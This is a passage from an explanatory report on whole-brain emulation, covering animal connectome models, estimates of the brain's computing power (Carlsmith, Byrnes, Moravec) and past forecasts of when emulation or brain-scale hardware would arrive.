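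A common test with a numerical score is useful because other modellers tend to choose their own comparisons. But a program can score well without containing anything like a neuron, by learning which patterns usually follow which. The recordings track calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, and most microscopes take only 1 to 30 whole-brain images a second, so a model could match the calcium signal and still get the individual spikes wrong.

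Schons expects the data to become more valuable once researchers finish mapping the wiring as well. They could then test whether a program given the wiring predicts activity better than one without it, especially in situations missing from the training data.

Models of smaller circuits in the fish have reproduced some of its neural activity and behavior. One, based on the wiring of part of the brainstem, predicted the activity of neurons that hold the eyes in position. Another, simZFish, combines a simple network with virtual eyes and a body. It turns to follow moving scenery, as a larva does, and has also run in a swimming robot. These models support the use of simple neurons for single reflexes, but no one has combined them into a model of the whole fish.

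### Rats and mice

Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, tried to build a piece of rodent brain on a computer before anybody had mapped one. In 2015 it published a reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex from young rats, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team recorded and traced a sample of real cells, then filled a virtual block of tissue with detailed compartment models of them. A program placed synapses where the branches of two neurons came close together, then removed some until the totals matched measurements. The team reported that the simulated activity resembled the results of several experiments without further adjustment.

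The project's ambitions drew more criticism than this result did. Markram had helped found the European Union's Human Brain Project, which had related goals and started in 2013 with a budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to its narrow focus and its management. Many of them thought a large simulation was premature while so little was known about the brain's parts. Schons is less critical. He credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, but says several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

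The reconstruction had a basic weakness as a test of emulation. A program had generated its connections, so it contained nothing that any particular rat had learned. It also had no senses or body. Researchers could compare its firing with typical firing in rat cortex, but they could not test whether it did what the same piece of cortex does in a rat. A 2020 model of mouse visual cortex has a similar limitation, because Billeh and colleagues inferred its connections from many separate experiments and tuned it to produce realistic firing.

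In 2025 the MICrONS project published better data, a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, which software identified. Before removing the tissue, researchers recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, so modellers can compare a neuron's connections with what it responded to in the living animal.

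But the block is only 0.2 per cent of the brain, and a model of it would need a substitute for the many signals its neurons receive from outside. Human proofreaders have corrected only a small fraction of the neurons, so much of the wiring map still contains errors. In an animal this size, recording neural activity is an even greater obstacle than mapping. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of a mouse's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings for the foreseeable future.

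### Why wiring does not determine activity

Electron microscopes don't show the receptors at each synapse, which affect how much current it passes, or the ion channels in the rest of the cell, which affect how the neuron responds. Without these data, Shiu's model uses the same values for every neuron and synapse, which cannot be true of a real fly.

Recordings of normal activity may not supply the missing values either. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B directly, with strength a, and also excites an inhibitory neuron that suppresses B with strength c. B's response to A is then

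a − c.

If B responds with a strength of 1, excitation of a = 2 and inhibition of c = 1 would explain it, but so would a = 10 and c = 9. More recordings of B alone would not distinguish the two cases. An experimenter can distinguish them by silencing the inhibitory neuron, which raises B's response to 2 in the first case and 10 in the second. The fly neuron aBN1 seems to be in a similar position, receiving direct excitation that other neurons cancel.

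Real circuits have many more unknowns. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder studied a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, varying the synapse strengths and membrane properties. Versions with very different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

This result is encouraging for modellers because they may not need the exact values to reproduce a behaviour. But it also means that a matching rhythm does not prove the values right. Two versions that agree under normal conditions might respond differently to a drug or a temperature change, much as the faulty Super Nintendo emulators worked until a game relied on the missing detail.

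A theoretical study by Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) examined what a connectome adds to a brain model. They created an artificial "teacher" network representing a brain and trained a "student" network to reproduce its output. The student had the same connections and connection strengths as the teacher, but did not start with the right properties for individual neurons. It often learned to produce the right output with different internal activity. When they also trained it on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons usually matched the teacher's as well.

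If brains work the same way, modellers could manage with recordings of a small part of a mammal's brain. However, the student's equations had the same form as the teacher's, and only some of the values were unknown, an advantage that brain modellers lack. If the teacher had also used neuropeptides, no setting of the student's parameters would have reproduced their effects exactly.

Researchers can get more of the missing information in two ways. The first is to stimulate or silence many neurons and record the effects, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm. Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to do this for every neuron in the worm's body, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. The second is to label molecules in the tissue before imaging it. In expansion microscopy, technicians make the tissue swell until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and fluorescent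 labels show which proteins are present. Schons reported in October 2025 that no connectome yet included such molecular labels.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend measuring wiring, molecules and activity in the same small animals, learning rules that predict activity from structure, and applying them to larger brains. The plan depends on the rules being similar across species. The worm may be a poor guide to larger brains because it relies heavily on gradual voltages and signals outside synapses.

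### How much detail is enough

A model that connects identical point neurons according to the fly's real wiring can predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. This is evidence that level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder captures much of what matters in those circuits, and that models can often leave out the shapes of neurons. The models' failures suggest adding background activity and neuropeptides first. Background activity can be added at level 4, but neuropeptides, which caused problems in both the fly and the worm, belong to level 6.

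This evidence covers only feeding and grooming, which are short, built-in responses. The synapses in Shiu's model never change, so the model cannot learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock, as a living fly can. No published model has reproduced both the full behaviour and the learning of any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten features, and none scored highly on all of them.

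Size aside, mammals may also be harder to model than flies because their cortex depends more on learning. Mineault points out that a fly's brain is much the same from one individual to the next, and that its wiring determines much of its function. A fly model can therefore use counts of the synapses between neurons, while a model of mammalian cortex would probably need accurate strengths for individual synapses.

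Readers of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disagreed about whether larger brains would tolerate cruder models of neurons. One argued that they would, because a single neuron in a worm may have a job that no other can do, whereas many neurons in a large brain are interchangeable and errors in a few of them matter less. Another replied that LSD changes perception and thought dramatically even though a dose puts only about a millionth of a gram into the brain, or around ten molecules per synapse by a rough estimate, because it affects a great many neurons in the same way. Leaving one signalling chemical out of a model could cause a similar bias. The first reader answered that LSD also visibly affects small groups of neurons in a dish, so modellers could catch such an error by testing their neurons against living tissue before they built a whole brain.

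## Replacing a simulated circuit by the function it computes

Models of worm and fly brains save computation by simplifying each neuron, but they still contain a unit for every neuron they cover. A programmer who knew what a group of neurons computes could replace them with code that computes the same thing, using operations that the host computer does efficiently. This code would be a functional equivalent, a program that does what a piece of brain does without copying how its cells do it. The pocket-calculator comparison suggests that this can save an enormous amount of computation when a manual exists. The brain has no manual, so the saving depends on how much researchers can find out about its circuits.

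### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three ways to describe a system that processes information: by the problem it solves (Marr's "computational" level), by the steps it follows (the algorithm), and by the physical parts that carry out those steps (the implementation).

For example, one task of the visual system is to find edges, the places in a scene where brightness changes sharply. A simple algorithm subtracts the brightness on one side of each point from the brightness on the other. A brain might implement this with a neuron that has excitatory synapses from one side and inhibitory synapses from the other, while a computer uses a subtraction instruction.

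Jonas and Kording noted in the 2016 preprint *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* that several algorithms can perform the same task, and that each algorithm can be implemented in several ways. An emulation of neurons copies the brain's own implementation. Somebody who knows the algorithm can instead choose an implementation that suits the host computer, and somebody who knows the task can also look for a better algorithm.

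Carlsmith calculates how much someone who doesn't know how a V100 graphics processor works could overestimate its computing power by counting transistors. The chip has 20 billion transistors and its clock ticks a billion times a second, so counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 operations a second. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times fewer. Counting synapses could overestimate a brain's computing power in the same way, although a count can also be too low if it omits parts that matter.

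### One edge filter for the whole view

Suppose a row of a picture has the brightness values 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. A program can find the edge by sliding the filter (−1, 0, +1) along the row. At each point, it subtracts the value on the left from the value on the right, which gives 0, 40, 40, 0 for the four middle points. The two 40s mark the edge.

The primary visual cortex, or V1, contains neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. Byrnes thinks it has hundreds of thousands of small patches that must each learn edge detection separately, while a program can share one set of filters. Suppose there are 200,000 patches, and each needs 64 filters of 11 by 11 numbers. The numbers to store are

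separate filters: 200,000 × 64 × 121 ≈ 1.5 billion
shared filters: 64 × 121 = 7,744.

Sharing the same filters across all 200,000 patches gives a 200,000-fold saving. It also speeds up learning, because an edge in any part of the view improves the filters for every other part.

Sharing the filters mainly saves memory traffic, since the processor can fetch them once and use them 200,000 times. The program still has to apply 7,744 numbers at each of 200,000 places, or 1.5 billion multiplications per picture. To reduce the arithmetic, the programmer has to know more about the filters. Some of them are the product of a vertical pattern of 11 numbers and a horizontal pattern of 11. A program that applies such a filter at every point can use one pattern after the other, which takes 22 multiplications per point instead of 121. A neuron-by-neuron copy would not include this shortcut.

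A computer engineer who commented on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that processors working in parallel each need their own copy of the filters. That is true, but 100 copies of 7,744 numbers would still need less than a megabyte at one byte per number. The engineer also noted that the retina's cells vary in density, so the same filter may not suit the whole view. Even with 100 versions of each filter, the program would store 2,000 times fewer numbers than the separate patches require.

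A more serious limit is that the visual cortex makes up only 18 per cent of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and Byrnes has no comparably neat example for most of the rest. If functional equivalents replace a share f of a simulation at negligible cost, the total cost falls by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f).

For f = 0.18, this is only 1.2.

Byrnes thinks the cerebellum exists mainly to compensate for slow signals between neurons, in which case a fast computer might not need it. A few people are born without one. Some reportedly have little loss of intelligence, but others have serious problems with movement and thinking. Although the cerebellum contains about 69 billion neurons, or 80 per cent of the brain's total, leaving it out would save far less than 80 per cent of the computation. Carlsmith points out that it has only about 10 per cent of the brain's mass and uses less than 10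 per cent of its energy. It probably also has a small share of the synapses, which account for most of the operations in many estimates.

### Scaling up from tasks that machines can do

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power in 1988 from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. About a million ganglion cells carry its output to the brain. Moravec treated the retina as a device that detects edges and motion, and knew from his work on robot vision that each detection took about 100 calculations. At ten detections a second per cell, the retina does

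1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 calculations a second.

The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina. Moravec rounded this up to 100,000 and got 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain.

Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method. It takes a program that already does the job of some part of the brain and divides the computing power the program uses by that part's share of the brain. He collected several other estimates of this kind and made one based on image recognition.

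| Task | Operations per second | Assumed share of the brain | Estimate for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting edges and motion (Moravec) | 10^9 | 1/100,000 | 10^14 |
| Transcribing speech (Eric Drexler, 2019) | 10^9 | More than 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Translating a sentence every second (Drexler) | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |
| Locating sounds (Ray Kurzweil, 2005) | 10^11 | 0.1% | 10^14 |
| Recognising images (Carlsmith's middle case) | 10^12 | 0.01 to 0.1% | 10^15 to 10^16 |

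The assumed shares are the weakest part of these estimates. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Moravec's method therefore gives results from 10^12 to 10^15, depending on the measure used.

The share of the visual cortex's capacity that image recognition uses is hard even to define. Carlsmith started with a 2020-era network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do and needs 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second. He multiplied that figure by 100 to allow for human advantages, such as coping better with unfamiliar kinds of pictures, and assumed that the task uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity. He admits that both numbers are little more than guesses. He compares estimating the share to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and doubts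 that there is a sensible answer.

The choice of task matters too. A person who multiplies two ten-digit numbers in their head uses a great many spikes on a calculation that takes a computer one operation. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said in 2018 that playing chess much better than any human takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes found this plausible, since a network for superhuman chess probably has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. But brains did not evolve to multiply or play chess. Carlsmith considers vision a better test of what neurons can do, because animals have always had to recognise food and predators.

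His own estimates, based on vision, ranged from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He took them as weak evidence that his mechanistic estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s was not much too low.

### Copying a cell's output and doing its job

Researchers have since built models of the retina that reproduce its output much more closely than Moravec's calculation could. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamander retinas until it could predict how ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. Carlsmith estimates that a version for 2,500 cells would need about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, and that a 2017 model of primate cells needs about 10^8. Moravec had allowed 1,000 calculations a second per cell, so these models use 10,000 to 100,000 times more computation. Scaling these per-cell figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

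Part of the difference arises because Moravec left out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, adjusting to changes in lighting and signalling when an expected flash fails to appear. But Carlsmith would be surprised if these extra functions explained a factor of 10,000 or more. He points out that networks which recognise objects in much larger pictures need only about 10^10 FLOP/s and plausibly detect edges along the way. The retina models probably need so much computation partly because they predict spikes, whereas Moravec considered only the useful information the spikes carry.

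The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cortical neuron shows how little a copy of a cell's output may save. Carlsmith puts it at about 10^10 FLOP/s. A model of the cell with 10,000 compartments, as Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, would need

10,000 × 1.2 million = 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s,

which is about the same. A model with five compartments would need 6 million FLOP/s, less than a thousandth as much as the network. The network's arithmetic does suit graphics processors, so it may run faster than its operation count suggests. A smaller network might also do as well.

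A network trained to match every spike has to learn all the ways a cell's output depends on its input, including any that make no difference to the animal. Training can find a match without identifying which details matter. Someone who knew that a cell's job was to detect edges could write a simpler program that ignored everything else the cell does. But that account of the cell's job is a hypothesis, and if it is wrong, the simpler program will fail as the inaccurate Super Nintendo emulators did.

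Recordings from groups of neurons suggest that brains contain a lot of redundancy. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) reported that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. If the rest of the activity is repetition that protects against noise, a computer could in principle track about ten numbers instead of thousands of cells. Carlsmith wrote that with more time, he would have investigated this possibility before any other. To replace the network this way, a programmer would still need to know how those numbers change over time and what other parts of the brain do with them.

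### Byrnes's estimate for AGI

Byrnes's claim about the RTX 4090 graphics card assumes a program that runs the brain's algorithms directly. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75 per cent chance that a PC with this card, which was already on sale in January 2023, could run an AGI at human speed. He gives an 85 per cent chance that a gaming PC sold in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better. By AGI he means a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that people have known how to build one for three years and have had time to make it efficient, so his percentages are not estimates of when AGI will exist.

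He starts from Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second and lowers the upper end to 10^14, mainly because he thinks the brain has closer to 10^14 synapses than 10^15. He allows one operation per spike, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. This gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, and the card can do 8.3 × 10^13.

Byrnes bases the figure of one operation partly on a model in which synapses work in clusters. A cluster produces a spike in the dendrite only if all its synapses, perhaps ten, are active at once, and one such cluster is enough. A computer can check these conditions with simple logical operations, which take much less computation than multiplying decimals. The engineer who had objected to the shared filters also argued that synapses differ in strength, so a program has to multiply and add. Byrnes replied that neuroscientists still disagree about whether some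 cortical synapses vary smoothly in strength or are simply on or off.

The factor of 100 for understanding the brain's algorithms would reduce 10^14 FLOP/s to 10^12. Byrnes keeps 10^14 as a cautious upper limit, so if his other numbers are right, his claim about the card doesn't depend on the factor. If the top of Carlsmith's range is right instead, the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s. Dividing by 100 leaves 10^15, about twelve times what the card can do.

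Byrnes did not justify the number 100, but in December 2025 he added the Super Nintendo emulators as an illustration. The clock speeds they need differ by a similar factor, 120, but the programmers of both emulators already knew the console's instruction set, so that factor reflects accuracy more than understanding. The V100 example suggests that understanding can reduce the computation needed by a factor of far more than 100. For brains, the factor could also be much smaller than 100, if neurons happen to be efficient at the operations the brain's algorithms require and processors are not.

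In June 2024 Byrnes corrected his limit on what an adult brain stores from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books or more almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text alone might take 3 gigabytes if Peek's brain compressed it well, and possibly much more.

The other mistake was to confuse the information a brain uses with the storage capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of guesses about the world, nearly all of them false, in case one gradually proves right. This might explain why engineers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one. An AGI that had finished learning could discard the failed guesses, but Byrnes expects a real AGI to keep learning while it works. He argues that fewer than 1 per cent of spikes at synapses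 would involve these guesses, and left his percentages unchanged.

Byrnes thinks that if he is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that AI researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with extra computation. He also worries that his memory argument is confused and that an AGI will need to store something for every synapse, which would take 10 to 100 terabytes in total. Researchers might also find a method in which only a small part is useful, such as an unnecessarily detailed brain simulation, and keep running the rest without realising they don't need it. He doubts this situation would last, because he expects somebody to identify the useful part within three years.

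### Neuroscience applied to a microprocessor

That expectation assumes researchers can work out what a circuit computes from measurements of it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the usual methods on the 6502, the processor whose transistors the Visual6502 project had traced. *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, by Jonas, describes a circular problem in brain research. The methods of analysis are untested because the data to test them on do not exist yet, so nobody knows whether those data will be worth collecting. The 6502 avoids the problem because engineers know how it works at every level, from the games it runs to its individual transistors.

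*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) simulated a microprocessor running the start of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The study recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors for ten seconds of each game and treated a transistor switching on as a neuron's spike.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" simulated the equivalent of brain damage by forcing each transistor in turn to stay on and checking whether each of three games still drew its first picture. The change made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two games for 200, and stopped only one for 186. Those 186 transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as adders, that only one of the games needed during start-up. A neuroscientist who found neurons like them might wrongly conclude that the brain has a *Donkey Kong* area.

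The other methods gave similarly misleading or incomplete results.

| Method | Result | How it compares with the real chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | None of the five examples shown controls brightness directly |
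| Compare pairs of transistors | Weak correlations in pairs, strong ones across the whole chip | The pattern resembles brain recordings but does not explain the computation |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ by region, as in a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether past activity in one region helps predict another | Some true links between regions | The method missed at least one obvious link |
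| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | These signals reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The last method resembles the work on groups of neurons, which found that their activity varied in ten independent ways. The six patterns captured real structure in the 6502's activity, but Jonas and Kording could interpret them only by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. None of the methods revealed that the chip reads instructions from memory, decodes them and carries them out one after another.

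Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences between brains and the chip should make the chip easier to analyse. Its transistors are all alike and behave the same way every time, there are only a few thousand of them, and an experimenter can record or change any one. Jonas and Kording accept that brains are analogue, far more parallel and the product of evolution, and that a neuron has many more inputs than a transistor, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

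A stronger objection is that the experiments were poor. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover only start-up, and many parts of the chip may have done little then. Jonas and Kording accept much of this, and say that damaging transistors would have been far more informative if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was running. They could also have searched for adders if a theory had told them that processors contain some. But neuroscientists have the same problem, because they can rarely get an animal to do something that uses only one kind of computation.

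Neuroscientists understand some circuits well, including much of the retina and the fly's motion detectors. In those cases they knew roughly what the circuit was for and could control its input. So the 6502 study is stronger evidence against the hope that more recordings alone will produce understanding than against neuroscience as a whole. It also supports the case for emulation, because a complete wiring diagram and an accurate rule for each transistor were enough to run *Donkey Kong*, even though analysis of the recordings failed to explain how the chip did it.

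### Whether understanding makes emulation unnecessary

Sandberg and Bostrom presented emulation as a way to build intelligence without first understanding it. Replacing simulated circuits with functional equivalents would reduce the computation an emulation needs, but it requires that understanding. A critic can therefore argue that anyone who knew enough to simplify an emulation drastically would know enough to build an AGI without scanning a brain.

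The formula for the total reduction in computation supports this argument. Reducing a simulation's computation 100-fold by replacing circuits with functions requires f to be at least 0.99. Researchers would therefore have to understand the circuits responsible for at least 99 per cent of the computation, and the rest is unlikely to contain everything that makes the brain intelligent. They might understand that much quickly if the cortex repeats the same basic algorithm everywhere, since one discovery would then apply to most of it. But they could then also program the algorithm and train it from scratch.

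On Byrnes's figures, the training would be cheap. He notes that raising a newborn to be a competent engineer of 20 takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. Twenty years is about 6 × 10^8 seconds, so at 10^14 FLOP/s, the training would take

6 × 10^8 × 10^14 = 6 × 10^22 operations.

Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 floating-point operations, five times as many. An AGI developer with the right algorithm would have little reason to scan a brain for what its owner had learned, unless the aim was to copy that person.

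The argument is weaker for simplifications below the level of the circuit. Researchers could discover that a few equations predict a neuron's spikes well enough, and use those equations for every neuron of that type, without knowing what the network as a whole computes. Replacing 10,000 compartments per neuron with five reduces the computation by a factor of 2,000, and it requires knowledge of cells rather than of intelligence. In Marr's terms, the simplified model still describes the implementation, so an emulation could come to need much less computation while the algorithm remained unknown.

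The case for emulation also depends on how much of human intelligence is inherited. Some people think evolution has filled the brain with finely tuned machinery that programmers will struggle to reproduce. If so, a team might know the cortex's learning rule and still fail to build an AGI because it lacked the inherited wiring that makes the rule work. An accurate scan would copy that wiring whether or not anyone understood it. Byrnes mostly rejects this view of the brain and expects the inherited part that matters for intelligence to consist of settings and an overall layout that a small team could find by trial and error.

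### AI models as partial equivalents

Training may also give an AI developer a functional equivalent of some part of the brain, even if the developer doesn't know how either one works. The developer specifies a task, supplies examples and lets a computer adjust a network until it performs well.

Networks trained to recognise pictures come to resemble the visual cortex in some ways. For example, their early layers learn edge filters like those in V1. Carlsmith describes a 2019 study by Cadena and colleagues, who used such a network to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' V1. The network explained 51.6 per cent of the variation in activity that depended on the picture. A network trained directly on the recordings explained slightly less, 49.8 per cent.

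However, most of V1's activity did not depend on the picture. Only about half of the 307 recorded neurons owed more than 15 per cent of their variation to what the monkey was shown, and among those the average was about 28 per cent. The network therefore explained something like

0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7 per cent

of the variation across V1, by Carlsmith's rough calculation. In mice, V1 also responds to the animal's own movements and to where the animal thinks it is in a maze. A program that names the objects in a picture does none of this, so it could not take over from V1 in an emulation.

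In his exchange with Byrnes, Cannell makes the bolder claim that language models and the brain's language areas perform mostly the same computation on very different hardware, because the task determines the solution. He cites studies that found similar patterns of activity in the two. Another reader looked at one of the studies and thought it showed only that parts of both respond in comparable ways to a word like "cat".

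Byrnes replied with a thought experiment. Suppose the visual cortex worked exactly like a network with shared filters, and scientists knew only about networks without them. They would find similar features in similar layers and might conclude that the cortex was one of the networks they knew. Most of their experiments would miss the differences, which would appear in how many examples each system needs and how it handles unusual pictures. Language models and people differ in how many examples they learn from. Cannell estimates that GPT-3 learned from hundreds of times as much language as a person does. He thinks this is because a larger network can learn more from less data, but it could also mean that the two use different algorithms for the same task.

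An AGI developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a program that does the task well is useful whatever algorithm it runs. For someone building an emulation, the more practical problem is that a language model takes in and produces text, while the brain's language areas exchange spikes with areas that handle hearing, memory and movement. A program that replaced the language areas would have to accept and produce the same signals, and somebody would first have to record those signals in a living brain.

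## Forecasts of emulation and the progress of other AI

Most forecasts of when computers will match the brain combine an estimate of the computing power a brain needs with a trend in the price of computing power. The predicted year is the one in which the trend reaches the estimate. Several of the predicted years have passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

### Early forecasts from the price of hardware

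In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used the retina to estimate the brain's computing power at 10^14 calculations a second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured it, so the check is weak.

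The fastest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of his estimate. He doubted that anyone would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what millions of people could already do, so he asked when the hardware would cost $1,000. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and roughly every year by the late 1990s. At that rate, the $1,000 machine would appear in the 2020s.

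Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, compared this trend with actual prices. Moravec's graph implied a 2015 price of about $1 per billion FLOP/s, while Grace estimated the actual price at $3. By the conversion she used, Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS is about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The RTX 4090 graphics card, on sale by January 2023, can do twice that, so Moravec was roughly right about when home computers would reach it.

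His success does not show that the target was right. He had in mind very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons, and he thought 1,000 instructions a second per neuron was probably too few to simulate a real one. His estimate had also risen a hundredfold from the figure he wrote up in 1974, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* as 10^12 operations a second. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a hundredfold error in the brain estimate moves the forecast by only about seven years.

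Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate, 10^16 calculations a second. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that computing power per dollar had gone from doubling every three years in the early twentieth century to doubling every year. The appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* forecasts that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second in about 2023, and that one cent would in about 2037. A list of his predictions in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, puts the $1,000 machine in 2020.

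Both dates for the $1,000 machine were too early. At the prices Carlsmith used for 2020, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Kurzweil's figure. The RTX 4090 falls short of Kurzweil's figure by a factor of 120, although calculations per second and FLOP/s are not quite the same unit.

The Computerwoche list also includes the prediction that computers would be able to simulate the entire human brain by 2025. Fudan's 2024 network might meet it on a generous reading. The network had 86 billion neurons, but it ran 120 times slower than a brain, its wiring was mostly guessed, and it did not reproduce anything a person does. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected researchers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain.

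### The roadmap's dates

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom forecast, for each level of detail, when $1 million would buy enough computing power to run a human brain at natural speed. They used two trends. Supercomputers had been getting ten times more powerful per dollar every 3.7 years, and ordinary computers every 6.4 years. A budget of $1 billion would bring the dates forward by about 11 years on the supercomputer trend and 19 years on the ordinary-computer trend.

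| Level of detail | $1 million, supercomputer trend | $1 million, ordinary-computer trend | $1 billion, supercomputer trend | $1 billion, ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 2019 | 2042 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 2033 | 2068 | 2022 | 2049 |
| 6. Metabolome | 2044 | 2087 | 2033 | 2068 |

The year 2019 thus refers to a $1 million machine that performs 10^18 FLOP/s. El Capitan had passed that speed by 2025, but it is one of the world's largest supercomputers. In 2020, $1 million spent on graphics processors bought about 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the supercomputer trend implied. On the ordinary-computer trend, $1 million would not have bought 10^16 FLOP/s until 2029. The price of computing therefore fell more slowly than the supercomputer trend implied, but faster than the ordinary-computer trend did.

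The billion-dollar dates give a similar result. If the supercomputer trend had held, $1 billion would have bought 10^22 FLOP/s in 2022. The xAI cluster could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, about a hundredth as much, and its 100,000 processors alone would cost $1 billion at $10,000 each.

Human-scale hardware has existed for only a few years, so the lack of a human emulation might mean only that nobody has had time to build one. Smaller brains are a fairer test because they need less computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom took a mouse to have 0.1 per cent of a human's synapses, which implied that a computer able to run a spiking model of a mouse brain would cost $1 million in 2008 on one trend and in 2023 on the other. They also thought that the computers of 2008 could already run many invertebrate brains, and saw no obstacle to attempting such an emulation.

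Eighteen years later, the best fly model reproduces parts of feeding and grooming, and no model covers a whole mouse brain. Computing power cannot have been the main obstacle for these animals. Sandberg and Bostrom had named computing power and funding for scanning facilities as the likely obstacles to large simulations. They were closer to the truth about scanning, and they also said that inferring a neuron's properties from images needed a research push.

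### Sandberg's simulation of possible futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added scanning and neuroscience to the hardware forecast. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to produce a range of outcomes. In his model, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is met:

arrival = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date).

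For the hardware date, the program picks a level of detail near level 5 (usually 4 to 6) and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then generates a possible path for computer prices, in which progress eventually levels off, and finds the year when the budget buys enough computing power. For the other two dates, it sets the start of serious scanning research at some point within 30 years. Scanning succeeds about 10 years after that, give or take 10. The time neuroscientists need to turn scans into working models varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

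Suppose that in one run the hardware is ready in 2045 and research starts in 2030. If scanning takes 12 years and the neuroscience takes 35, the scans are ready in 2042 and the models in 2065, so emulation arrives in 2065.

Sandberg ran 100,000 such scenarios. Among those in which emulation arrived, 2.4 per cent had it before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56 per cent of these, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. In about 20 per cent of all scenarios, computers never became good enough.

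Some of these results depend heavily on the price data, though the median is more stable than the explanation of what causes the delay. With an older set of computer prices, the median moved only from 2064 to 2059, but the share of scenarios in which hardware never became good enough rose from 20 to 51 per cent. Neuroscience also replaced hardware as the most common last step.

How much warning people would get depends on which requirement is met last. If it is hardware, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone can track how much more computing power is needed. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough might follow decades of apparent failure, when computers are already cheap enough to run many copies. Work on flies and mice so far looks more like the second case.

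Sandberg advised readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses. The model also assumes that emulation is possible and that scans can be turned into working brain models. The predicted probability of emulation by 2026 was very low, so the fact that it has not arrived barely tests the forecast.

### The cost of collecting data

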